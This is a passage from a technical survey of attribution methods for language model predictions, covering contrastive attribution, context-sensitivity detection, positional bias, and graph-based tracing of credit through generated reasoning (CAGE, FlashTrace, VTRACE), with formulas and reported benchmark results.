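"From" has a large effect on the prediction. It requires a verb ending in "-ing" here, which makes "barking" far more likely than "bark" or "barked", but it also makes "crying" and "walking" more likely. The model has to select the part of speech, the verb form and the meaning all at once, and an ordinary attribution score combines the evidence for all three. Someone reading the heat map usually wants to know about the meaning, so the credit on "from" is accurate but doesn't explain what they want to know.

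The architecture also favours the last token. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position, which starts as that token's embedding. The residual connection can carry information about the last token, "from", to the output layer without attention. "Dog" can influence the prediction only if some attention head moves information from its position. A high score on the last token is therefore normal for almost any text.

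### Subtracting the score for an alternative

*Contrastive attribution* explains why the model preferred the target $t$ to a named alternative $a$. It attributes the difference between their logits, which also determines how much more probable the target is:

$$\log \frac{p(t)}{p(a)} = z_t - z_a$$

Suppose a method splits each logit into a constant $b$ and a contribution $s_i$ from each context token. The difference is then

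$$z_t - z_a = (b_t - b_a) + \sum_i \big[s_i(t) - s_i(a)\big],$$

so a token that supports both words equally gets a score of zero. The following table uses invented contributions for three tokens of the prompt.

| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" − "crying" | "barking" − "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
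| "from" | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

"From" supplies more than half of the logit for "barking" but almost none of the difference between that logit and the logit for "crying" or "walking". "Dog" explains why the model scored "barking" above "crying", and "stop" explains why it scored "barking" above "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2's real scores.

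The subtraction also removes credit that is spurious whatever question the attribution is meant to answer. If a comma raised every logit equally, it would leave the probabilities unchanged but still get credit for the target's logit. It would get no credit for the difference between two logits.

Most attribution methods need little change to become contrastive. Contrastive gradient times input is $\nabla_{e_i}(z_t - z_a)\cdot e_i$, which takes one backward pass. Contrastive ablation subtracts the drop in the alternative's logit from the drop in the target's, and each run of the model already provides both logits. The gradient norm has a contrastive version too, but a norm is never negative, so it cannot show which of the two words a token supports.

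Token Activation Map also subtracts one map from another, but it has to estimate how much to remove. Contrastive attribution doesn't need that estimate, because the model itself computes the logit difference.

### Tests on pairs of sentences

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself", so the relevant word is known in advance. Their measure is the average of one divided by that word's rank, which is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Some results for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 follow, where "distance" is the average number of tokens from the relevant word to the target.

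| What the model must match | Distance | Random scores | Gradient times input | Contrastive version | Ablation | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun to a person's gender | 2.9 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Verb to its subject, with another noun between | 3.9 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| Noun to "this" or "those", adjacent | 1.0 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
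| Noun to "this" or "those", with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |

The contrastive versions do better than the ordinary ones, except when the relevant word is right before the target. In that case, ordinary gradient times input is almost perfect, with a score of 0.983. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", its score falls to 0.354, which is worse than random. The method probably ranks the last token first in almost every sentence, and that token is the relevant word only when there is no adjective.

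This doesn't explain why the contrastive versions did poorly in the adjacent case. The word "this" makes "mouse" preferable to "mice", yet contrastive ablation found it less often than random scores did. On GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, contrastive ablation scored 0.811 on the same sentences. These results therefore depend heavily on the model, and the failure isn't inherent in the method.

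The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would choose. In "A report about the Impressionists has won", that word is "report", but "A" also shows that the subject is singular. A method that credits "A" can lose points even if the model did rely on "A".

In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each condition had 800 answers. Without a heat map, 61.4 percent were correct. With gradient times input heat maps, 64.0 percent were correct, and with the contrastive version, 65.6 percent. The corresponding figures for ablation were 63.1 and 64.6 percent. The contrastive versions thus led to 13 and 12 more correct answers than the standard ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

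In half of the examples, GPT-2 had given the wrong word a higher probability. Participants with contrastive maps predicted these errors 52 percent of the time, barely above chance. Participants called contrastive ablation maps useful 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for ordinary ablation maps, but their accuracy improved far less than these ratings did.

### Tracing logit differences through the layers

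*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which doesn't use gradients. The final hidden state is the sum of the last token's embedding and everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks added to it. The output layer converts each addition into a change in the logit, and the additions from attention can be split further by the position they came from. Because each position already contains a mixture of tokens, ALTI-Logit then estimates each token's share.

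In the paper's example, the model completes "Once upon a" with "time". The positions of "upon" and "a" add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". If "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, its score is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. Subtracting the same score for an alternative word gives the contrastive version.

On BLiMP and two similar datasets, ALTI-Logit matched the grammatical evidence better than contrastive gradients and ablation. In "A report about the Impressionists has", it identified "report" as the evidence for "has", while the three older methods missed it and disagreed with one another. Without its estimate of mixing, ALTI-Logit gave similar results overall but did worse when the evidence was far from the target.

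ALTI-Logit credits individual tokens with what attention adds, but not with what the feed-forward blocks add, and this omission matters particularly for grammar. Ferrando and colleagues found feed-forward neurons that favour singular nouns after "this" or "that", so the token scores omit part of the explanation for such a noun. They recommend using ALTI-Logit alongside other methods as a debugging aid, and note that their test sentences have a very regular structure.

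### Explaining failures on realistic benchmarks

Real prompts are longer and messier, and nobody has marked the relevant word in advance. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), GAIA2 (tool-using agents), MATH, and EvalPlus (programming). They used AttnLRP to attribute the logit difference between the first wrong token and a better one.

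Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. For the alternative, Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens that would put the answer back on a correct course. If there was none, they tried a larger model's candidates, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. The wrong token's logit had to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least about 2.7 times as probable.

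Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17 percent on GAIA2 to 41 percent on MATH. The most common obstacle was finding a suitable alternative token. None was found for two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. When a model has misunderstood a task, there may be no single token that would fix its answer.

A more detailed analysis covers 57 of the remaining cases, from every benchmark except GAIA2. The heat map showed an apparent cause in 34 of them and none in the other 23. If these proportions held for all 926 failures, contrastive heat maps would explain about one in eight. Mathematics errors were the hardest to explain, and many remained unexplained even after tracing the scores through the layers. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit while computing $(1.0175)^{20}$. Such a mistake happens in the arithmetic inside the network, so there may be no word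 in the prompt that caused it.

Deciding whether a heat map "reveals" a cause takes human judgment. Two annotators initially agreed on 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88 percent.

The most common pattern was too little credit on a relevant word. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where it could have written "and". A larger model's heat map showed signs that "commas" in the instruction had counted against the comma, but the smallest model's map showed none.

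In other cases, an irrelevant word had too much influence. One function had to accept two numbers in either order, but the model began a loop with `range(a` instead of `range(min(`. Much of the credit went to an irrelevant earlier "(a", which is a case of irrelevant dependence if the score is right.

To check the scores without relying on annotators, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked tokens from the highest score downward until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with ordinary gradients. The comparison suggests that AttnLRP finds influential tokens, but it didn't include a random ordering, and the model's new first choice could also be wrong.

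### How much depends on the alternative

Contrast removes whatever credit the target and the alternative have in common, so it removes credit for grammar only when both words fit the grammar. If "from" contributes −1.0 to the logit of "bark" in the earlier example, its score against "bark" is $4.0 - (-1.0) = 5.0$, and it dominates the heat map again. That is the right result for a question about the verb's form, but a clearly unsuitable alternative will bring back the credit that the subtraction was meant to cancel.

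Cancellation can also hide the source of a word. Suppose a company report states, "Revenue fell by 12 percent, after a forecast of 15 percent", and a model's summary gives the figure as 12. Contrasting "12" with "15" usefully cancels the credit for words that only call for a number. But if an auditor scores whole sentences, this sentence may get almost no credit because it supports both numbers, even though the ordinary score for "12" would have pointed to it.

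The choice of alternative seems to matter less when the question stays the same. Tan and colleagues tried three further alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. Yin and Neubig compared GPT-2's maps for thousands of alternatives and found that the maps for similar words formed groups. When the target was "he", for instance, the maps for "she", "her" and "herself" were in the same group. So an auditor can probably swap "crying" for another verb that doesn't suit dogs, but swapping it for "walking" changes the question.

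Attributing the log-probability instead of the logit avoids having to name an alternative. Its gradient is an average of contrasts with every word $w$ in the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

$$\nabla \log p(t) = \sum_w p(w)\,\nabla(z_t - z_w)$$

After "from", most of the weight is on verbs ending in "-ing", so much of the grammatical credit cancels. However, the map mixes the reasons for rejecting "crying" with the reasons for rejecting "walking". Ablation does not cancel the grammatical credit, because removing "from" makes words of other forms probable again.

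### Finding the words that need the context

Another option is to compare the model's predictions with and without context, instead of comparing two words. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) describes PECoRe, a method that treats the text before the sentence being translated as the context. It first looks for generated tokens whose predictions change when this context is missing, and explains only those.

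The first step takes the translation that the model wrote with the context and computes its probabilities again without it. The wording stays fixed, so each token has two predictions after the same generated prefix. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{with}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}(w)}{p_{\text{without}}(w)}$$

Tokens whose $D$ is more than one standard deviation above the example's average count as context-sensitive. The second step uses gradients to attribute the difference between the two predictions to the context words. In one example, the model translates "they" into French as "elles" with the context and "ils" without it. PECoRe then searches the context for the words that showed "they" were female.

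In the summary "Revenue fell by 12 percent", the first step would probably select "12" and skip "percent". Without the report, the model could hardly predict the number, but "percent" would still be a likely word after "12". Nobody then has to look at the heat map for "percent", so the credit it shows for "12" causes no confusion.

Sarti and colleagues compared PECoRe with human annotations of 650 English–French translations that involve ambiguous pronouns or words with several meanings. For the first step, the divergence matched or beat measures that consider only the chosen token. The share of gradient credit that fell on the context did poorly. Much of a token's credit can therefore fall on the context even when the token depends little on it, so these shares can mislead anyone who uses them to judge whether an answer came from a document.

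In the second step, agreement with the annotators dropped when PECoRe had to find the context-sensitive tokens itself, especially for pronouns. It dropped most for attention weights from the best single head, and results varied widely from one sentence to the next. Some apparent mistakes in the first step were not mistakes, because the annotators had marked only certain kinds of dependence.

The experiment also shows why the first step is needed. The largest bilingual model translated the ambiguous pronoun correctly in 83 percent of the film dialogues, but the context was necessary in only 58 percent. In the other correct translations, the model would have been right without the context, typically because the correct pronoun was the masculine one it uses by default. For words with several meanings, the default is the most frequent meaning. An ordinary heat map would still credit the context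 in these cases, and a reader could easily conclude that the context determined the choice.

On unannotated Wikipedia text, PECoRe found cases in which context led the model to mistranslate. One passage described a king and Madam Elizabeth, whom a mob of market women forced back to Paris. The model translated "they" as the feminine "elles", though French uses "ils" for a mixed pair, and PECoRe traced the error to the mention of the market women. In another passage, the model turned a rugby score of 26-00 into "26:00" after a sentence that gave the time as 10:00. In both cases the model appears to have depended on irrelevant context, so the highlighted words are useful clues to what went wrong.

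### Linking words and substantive words

Withholding the context requires another run of the model. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead select words by type. They distinguish *linking tokens*, which hold a sentence together, from *substantive tokens*, which carry its content. Using relevance propagation, they found that linking tokens depend mostly on earlier words of the same sentence, while substantive tokens also depend on distant parts of the context.

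This fits the example with "from" and would explain why heat maps for words like "the" rarely lead back to a source document. But the only evidence is example heat maps, six of them for one answer about hair growth. Defining substantive tokens as those that use the information the user provided also assumes part of the result. A stronger test would classify words by part of speech beforehand, then compare how far each class is from the tokens credited for it across thousands of sentences.

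The distinction matters when combining the maps for a whole answer. If an answer has four linking tokens for every substantive one, and a source sentence scores 0.5 for each substantive token and zero for the others, the sentence's average score is 0.1. Hu and colleagues therefore average only over nouns, verbs, negations, names and similar expressions.

They used the filtered scores to detect statements that a source document doesn't support. On answers from Llama-7B, their detector reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.6 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for an earlier detector that used unfiltered scores. The new detector also includes a trained classifier that takes the text itself as input, so the improvement may not come from the filter.

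Hu and colleagues suggest that unsupported statements arise when the model treats a substantive word as a linking word and predicts it from the sentence being written instead of from the document. Credit that falls mostly on that sentence could therefore be a useful warning sign of an unsupported statement. But correct words, such as "percent", can also depend mostly on nearby text.

Filtering by word type can also discard the token that matters. In the itinerary that was supposed to have no commas, the token to explain was a comma, and the instruction against commas was far back in the prompt. PECoRe's comparison could have kept the comma because it measures how much a token depends on the context instead of inferring this from the type of word.

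### Preferences for positions and words

Some credit may reflect a method's bias toward certain positions or words, whatever the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods for such bias: plain gradients, gradient times input, two versions of Integrated Gradients, and LIME and Partition SHAP, which both alter the input and measure the effect. They trained BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no position or word could help predict the label, and the classifiers performed at chance.

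For each sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token got the highest score. With no preference, the top-scoring tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions, and the researchers measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of commas and full stops, plain gradients scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. Basic Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but with ModernBERT it gave full stops the highest score more often than commas.

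The biases also varied with the classifier. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same amount on the third. But it had more lexical bias (a preference for particular tokens) on all three. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, though with only two models it could be a coincidence.

Even with random labels, a classifier's output may depend more on the first token than on the tenth, so some of the measured preference could accurately describe the classifier. Comparing methods on the same classifier partly resolves this. If plain gradients favour the start and Integrated Gradients do not, the difference must come from the methods.

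A second experiment used real sentences. Each input joined three sentences that all stated a cause, or three that stated none, and appeared in all six orders. Without position bias, the token with the highest attribution should come equally often from the first, second and third sentence. With BERT, it came somewhat more often from the last, particularly when no sentence stated a cause. ModernBERT showed less bias overall, but the methods disagreed on inputs that stated causes, with a bias score of 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

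These figures don't apply directly to text generators. BERT-type models read in both directions, and here they predicted one label for the whole text. In a generator, the last position produces the prediction and the first is often an attention sink, so a bias toward either end could differ in cause and size.

The experiments also don't show whether attribution methods favour words because they are common. Full stops and commas are both very frequent, so a preference for one over the other must have another cause. AT2 credited function words in the password test, but this doesn't settle the question because such words often serve a grammatical purpose. One could test for frequency by replacing a common word with a rarer synonym, such as "big" with "sizeable", which would keep its position and most of its meaning. If the swap changed the word's attribution score much more than it changed the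 effect of deleting the word, frequency would be a likely reason.

A similar approach would work for position. Researchers could shuffle equally relevant sentences in a prompt and delete each one in turn, to see whether its effect on the prediction changes along with its attribution score. The deletions are necessary because a sentence's position also affects how much the generator relies on it, as the prompt with contradictory passwords showed.

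## Credit absorbed by the model's own earlier output

In the summary "Revenue fell by 12 percent", most of the credit for "percent" went to "12", a token the model had written itself. In a long answer, this can happen at almost every step. The last token may have thousands of the model's own words in its context, which leaves little credit for the prompt. The scores can accurately measure how much each earlier token contributed, but people read them as evidence of how the prompt shaped the answer.

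### Five choices behind a heat map

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should state five choices, which together make up an *attribution contract*:

- the number being explained, such as the target's logit or log-probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- which part of the output is the target
- the process by which the model generates text
- which tokens may receive credit

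Suppose the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black" and the model writes "Le chien est noir". Integrated Gradients can give different explanations for the same model and text, depending on which tokens may receive credit and which output is being explained. If both the prompt and the generated prefix may receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If the prefix stays fixed and only the prompt may receive credit, most of it goes to "black". A third option is to explain the whole French sentence at once, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and crediting only the prompt.

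Confusing these contracts can mislead a developer investigating why a summary contains an invented fact. If most of the credit goes to the summary's earlier words, the developer may conclude that the source document had no influence, a mistake Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. The developer may then adjust how the model chooses its words, when the better fix would start with a passage in the document.

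### How much credit the prefix takes

Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure the prefix's share of the credit in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The prompts were 120 short factual questions from Natural Questions Open, and the answers had at most 16 tokens. The first column of figures shows the average division of credit, ignoring the sign of the scores. The second shows the division that would result from deleting the prefix's scores and rescaling the rest.

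| Part of the context | Share of credit | Share without the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% | 51% |
| Generated prefix | 29% | – |
| Question | 25% | 35% |
| System prompt | 10% | 14% |

The template tokens are markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of their credit falls on the marker that opens the text, which is an attention sink. Deleting the prefix's scores would therefore leave a map in which the template has more credit than the question, so the prefix and the template need separate corrections.

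Deleting the generated tokens' scores also gives different results from holding those tokens fixed. Integrated Gradients normally moves every embedding from zero to its actual value. To hold the generated tokens fixed, Nguyen used their actual embeddings in the baseline too, so they never moved and scored exactly zero. This changed how the prompt tokens ranked by score. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and on average only 56 percent of the top five tokens were the same.

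A small function shows why the ranking of prompt tokens can change. Let $f = 1.5\,x\,g + z$, where $x$ and $z$ stand for prompt tokens, $g$ stands for a generated token, and each goes from 0 to 1. If all three move together, $x$ and $g$ split the credit for their product and get 0.75 each, while $z$ gets 1. If $g$ stays at 1 throughout, $x$ gets 1.5 and ranks above $z$. A prompt token that matters only in combination with the prefix therefore looks less important when the prefix shares the credit. Gradient times input and single-token ablation don't have this problem, because they assess each prompt token with the actual prefix in place.

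The effect was similar when Nguyen explained the target's log-probability instead of its logit and changed nothing else. The rank correlation was 0.57. Some of the reordering may be numerical error, because the approximated integral was far from complete on this model. The shares also come from one method and very short answers, so they are weak evidence of what happens after pages of reasoning.

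### Excluding the prefix or passing its credit back

Holding the prefix fixed works well for finding what the prompt added at a particular step. For example, after the model has written "Le chien est", it still needs the word "black" from the prompt to produce "noir". The method would also help an auditor find which sentence of a report supplied the figure in "Revenue fell by 12 percent", as long as the model took the figure directly from the report.

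Scoring prompt tokens with the model's earlier output held fixed works badly if that output already contains the answer. Suppose a prompt asks how many pens are in 3 boxes of 4, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". With the working held fixed, the model can copy the answer from it, so changing the 4 in the prompt may hardly affect the final "12". The prompt's low scores would accurately measure its direct influence, but someone who wants to know where the answer came from needs its indirect influence too. To include that, the credit given to the working has to be passed back to the "3" and "4" in the prompt.

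Explaining the whole response at once, as ContextCite does, captures some of this, because the "4" in the prompt affects the probability of the working. But it also credits anything that influenced a digression in the reasoning, even if the digression didn't affect the answer. Subtracting the earlier words' maps, as Token Activation Map does, would be worse than either, because the working and the answer depend on the same numbers in the prompt.

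### Credit as a graph

Walker and Ewetz pass credit back with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which represents every token as a node in a graph, with an arrow to each later token it influenced. Almost any attribution method can supply the arrows' weights.

CAGE first applies the chosen method to every generated token, not just to the answer. This gives a table in which $T_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for the prediction of token $i$. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total:

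$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

The credit that each generated token assigns to earlier tokens now sums to one. Prompt tokens have no earlier tokens to credit, so their rows are all zeros.

The matrix $A$ contains the direct credit. Its square contains the credit that passes through one intermediate token, its cube the credit that passes through two, and so on. Adding these up gives the total credit:

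$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because credit can move only to earlier tokens and must eventually reach the prompt. For every generated token, the prompt's entries in $Y$ add up to one. CAGE explains an answer of several tokens by adding their rows.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens and the model generates two more. An attribution method assigns 0.8 of the credit for the first generated token to prompt token 1 and 0.2 to prompt token 2. For the second generated token, it assigns 0.1 to prompt token 1, 0.3 to prompt token 2, and 0.6 to the first generated token.

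| Credit for | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, direct | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second generated token, direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second generated token, passed back | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 | – |

Direct credit favours prompt token 2 over prompt token 1. Deleting the generated token's score of 0.6 would make that lead look larger, at 75 to 25 percent. Redistributing the 0.6 to the prompt tokens that influenced the generated token puts prompt token 1 ahead.

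This is the same idea as attention rollout, except that credit moves through the generated text instead of through the layers. To save computation, Walker and Ewetz use sentences as the nodes and average the token scores between each pair of sentences, so their results don't show whether CAGE helps with misplaced credit on single tokens such as commas.

### How well CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods. The first masks each sentence in turn. Context length probing does the same but measures the change in the model's whole next-token distribution, and ReAGent replaces text with another model's suggestions instead of masking it. The fourth method is Integrated Gradients, and the fifth multiplies Integrated Gradients scores by attention weights. Walker and Ewetz compared each combination with the usual practice of deleting the scores on generated text.

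The tests used three datasets. MorehopQA contains questions that require several steps of reasoning about a passage. Each Facts prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for a list of three. Math consists of word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

The main test replaces the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers one by one, from the highest score downward, and averages the probability of the original output over the steps. Lower is better for this average, called RISE, because the probability falls quickly when the sentences that most affect the output are replaced first. The last column shows coverage, for which higher is better. All figures are for Qwen 3 8B, with direct credit first and CAGE second.

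| Attribution method | MorehopQA | Facts | Math | Coverage on Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
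| Masking sentences | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons across the four models and two metrics, RISE and MAS. MAS is a variant of RISE that also measures whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the falls in probability. The average improvement was 11 percent on MorehopQA and Facts and 16 percent on Math.

However, the improvement depends heavily on the underlying method. On this model, RISE fell by 21 to 26 percent for ReAGent and sentence masking, but by less than 9 percent for the other three, and some of those differences are too small to matter. The choice of method can also matter more than whether CAGE is used. On MorehopQA, context length probing without CAGE did much better than Integrated Gradients with it.

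The coverage measure is flawed, although its results look more impressive, with an average improvement of 40 percent across the four models and a maximum of 134 percent. It counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the relevant sentences, or between 17 and 50 percent when there are three. In the printed example, relevant and unrelated sentences alternate, so a map that gave every sentence the same score would achieve perfect coverage. Passing credit back mixes the scores of several steps, which tends to even them out, so part of the improvement may come from smoothing. RISE is better evidence because it depends on how the sentences rank by score, and a uniform map ranks them all equally.

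One of Walker and Ewetz's examples from Facts is also ambiguous. The model lists claims 2, 3 and 5 from its prompt, and the heat map is supposed to explain why it wrote claims 3 and 5. CAGE also credits claim 2. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was keeping track of what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. They may be right, but CAGE would credit claim 2 whenever the underlying method gave any credit to the first sentence of the list, even by mistake. For an auditor who only wants to know where claim 3 came from, the credit on claim 2 is spurious either way, so passing credit back can itself create a question mismatch.

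### What the graph leaves out

CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards the influence of words that made a prediction less likely. In the itinerary that was supposed to contain no commas, the instruction should have made every comma less likely, but CAGE cannot show this. It also misses words that helped produce the answer by suppressing an intermediate statement that would have led away from it. Liang and colleagues keep negative influence by using signed scores to explain the whole fixed response at once, which avoids passing credit from token to token.

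Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because multiplying them along long paths makes the signs flip and the sizes explode. In their test on 100 MorehopQA examples, using sentence masking on Qwen 3 14B, CAGE reduced RISE from 0.179 to 0.139. The benefit disappeared when they didn't divide the rows by their totals, with RISE at 0.183. They write that relaxing either constraint always makes the results worse, but for attention times Integrated Gradients on the 8B model, RISE was slightly better without the division (0.346 versus 0.351).

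Dividing by the total can also create spurious credit. Suppose the model writes "A year has 12 months" in the middle of a calculation. It doesn't need the prompt for this, so all the scores in that row may be tiny. After the division, the scores still add up to one, so the sentence passes on as much credit as one the model copied from the prompt. The sentence's contribution to the answer is then credited to some part of the prompt. A comparison with and without the context, as in PECoRe, could identify such sentences before their credit is passed on.

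CAGE also assumes that influence is linear, so a token passes on its credit in the same proportions whatever the later token used it for. Suppose the model writes "The Oslo office lost 12 million", taking the city from one sentence of the prompt and the loss from another, and later adds the 12 million to a total. Credit for the total then goes to both source sentences, although the city had nothing to do with the sum. Using tokens as nodes would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a hidden state can also carry several pieces of information for different later uses.

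CAGE also passes back errors in the underlying scores. In the earlier example, suppose the underlying method wrongly gave half of the first generated token's credit to an attention sink, leaving 0.4 and 0.1 for the two prompt tokens. The sink then receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the credit for the second generated token, even though that token's direct scores gave it nothing. The prompt tokens end up with 0.34 and 0.36, which reverses their order. The scores therefore need correcting for sinks before they go into the graph. The problem may grow with length. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) warns that its own graph of attention weights may become noisier in very long contexts.

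### FlashTrace and long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and building the full table for CAGE takes one attribution per generated token. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace for such outputs. In their pilot, the share of credit on reasoning tokens rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent as the reasoning got longer. The recovery rate, which is the share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth, was 26 percent with a direct answer and 9 percent with reasoning. However, the pilot used only one example, and the paper is inconsistent about which attribution method it used.

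FlashTrace scores a vector $z$ by how much smaller the hidden state $y$ would be without it:

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ reduces this sum from 4 to 2, so $z$ scores 2. A vector that points against $y$ scores zero, so FlashTrace also discards negative influence.

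It saves time by treating a whole stretch of text as one target. It adds up the hidden states of the target tokens, adds up what each source token $j$ contributed to them, and compares the two sums. For an attention head, the second sum is easy to compute:

$$\sum_{i} a_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i} a_{ij}$$

The software can add the attention weights, which are single numbers, and multiply the long vector $v_j$ by their sum once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes, the fastest of the older methods. However, this summing lets opposite contributions cancel. If a source token adds (1, 0) at one target position and (−1, 0) at another, its total is zero, and it gets no credit despite affecting both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't see it harm their results.

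To pass credit back, FlashTrace first explains the final answer. It then explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it received in the first pass. If $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores from the two passes, and $\rho$ is the share of credit that fell on the reasoning in the first, the final scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}.$$

Suppose the first pass puts 10 percent of the credit on the prompt and 90 percent on the reasoning, and the second pass moves 30 percent of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt then receives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 of the credit. The method discards the other 63 percent, which is still on the reasoning. More passes would move more of it to the prompt, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra pass in their main experiments. CAGE continues until all the credit has reached the prompt.

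FlashTrace did especially well on variable tracking, in which assignments such as "X2 = X1" are scattered through irrelevant text and the model has to follow a chain of them. The table shows the percentage of relevant tokens that each method ranked in the top tenth, with 100 prompts per column.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one sentence at a time | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
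| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 51.4 |

FlashTrace recovered three to five times as much as Information Flow Routes, the method it extends. But the two methods performed almost equally when the prompt contained two magic numbers to look up. One would expect this if passing credit back helps mainly when the model has to combine facts in several steps.

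But the only experiment that isolates the extra pass doesn't confirm this explanation. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace had a RISE score of 0.127 without the extra pass, 0.128 with it, and 0.133 with three extra passes. The corresponding MAS scores were 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. The first extra pass had practically no effect, although Pan and colleagues write that it significantly improves faithfulness. FlashTrace beat Information Flow Routes on this dataset, which scored 0.146 on RISE, but it would have done so without the extra pass. Running the variable tracking test without the extra pass would show whether that pass accounts for the large gains there.

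Treating the reasoning as a single target also loses some accuracy. A version that traced every reasoning token separately reached 0.116 on MorehopQA, about 10 percent better than FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Pan and colleagues recommend this slower version when precise token scores matter. They found that FlashTrace can spread credit too thinly when the evidence is many small clues, and that it sometimes gives formatting and connecting words too much credit.

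### Following every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence* that one or two passes miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak paths. Their method, VTRACE, is for models that reason about images. In one example, an important clue to the answer was an officer's cap, which the model's reasoning mentioned indirectly, with words such as "wearing" and "badge". The image patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct credit, 51st by the strongest single path, and second when VTRACE added up all paths.

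The sum has almost the same form as in CAGE:

$$R = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

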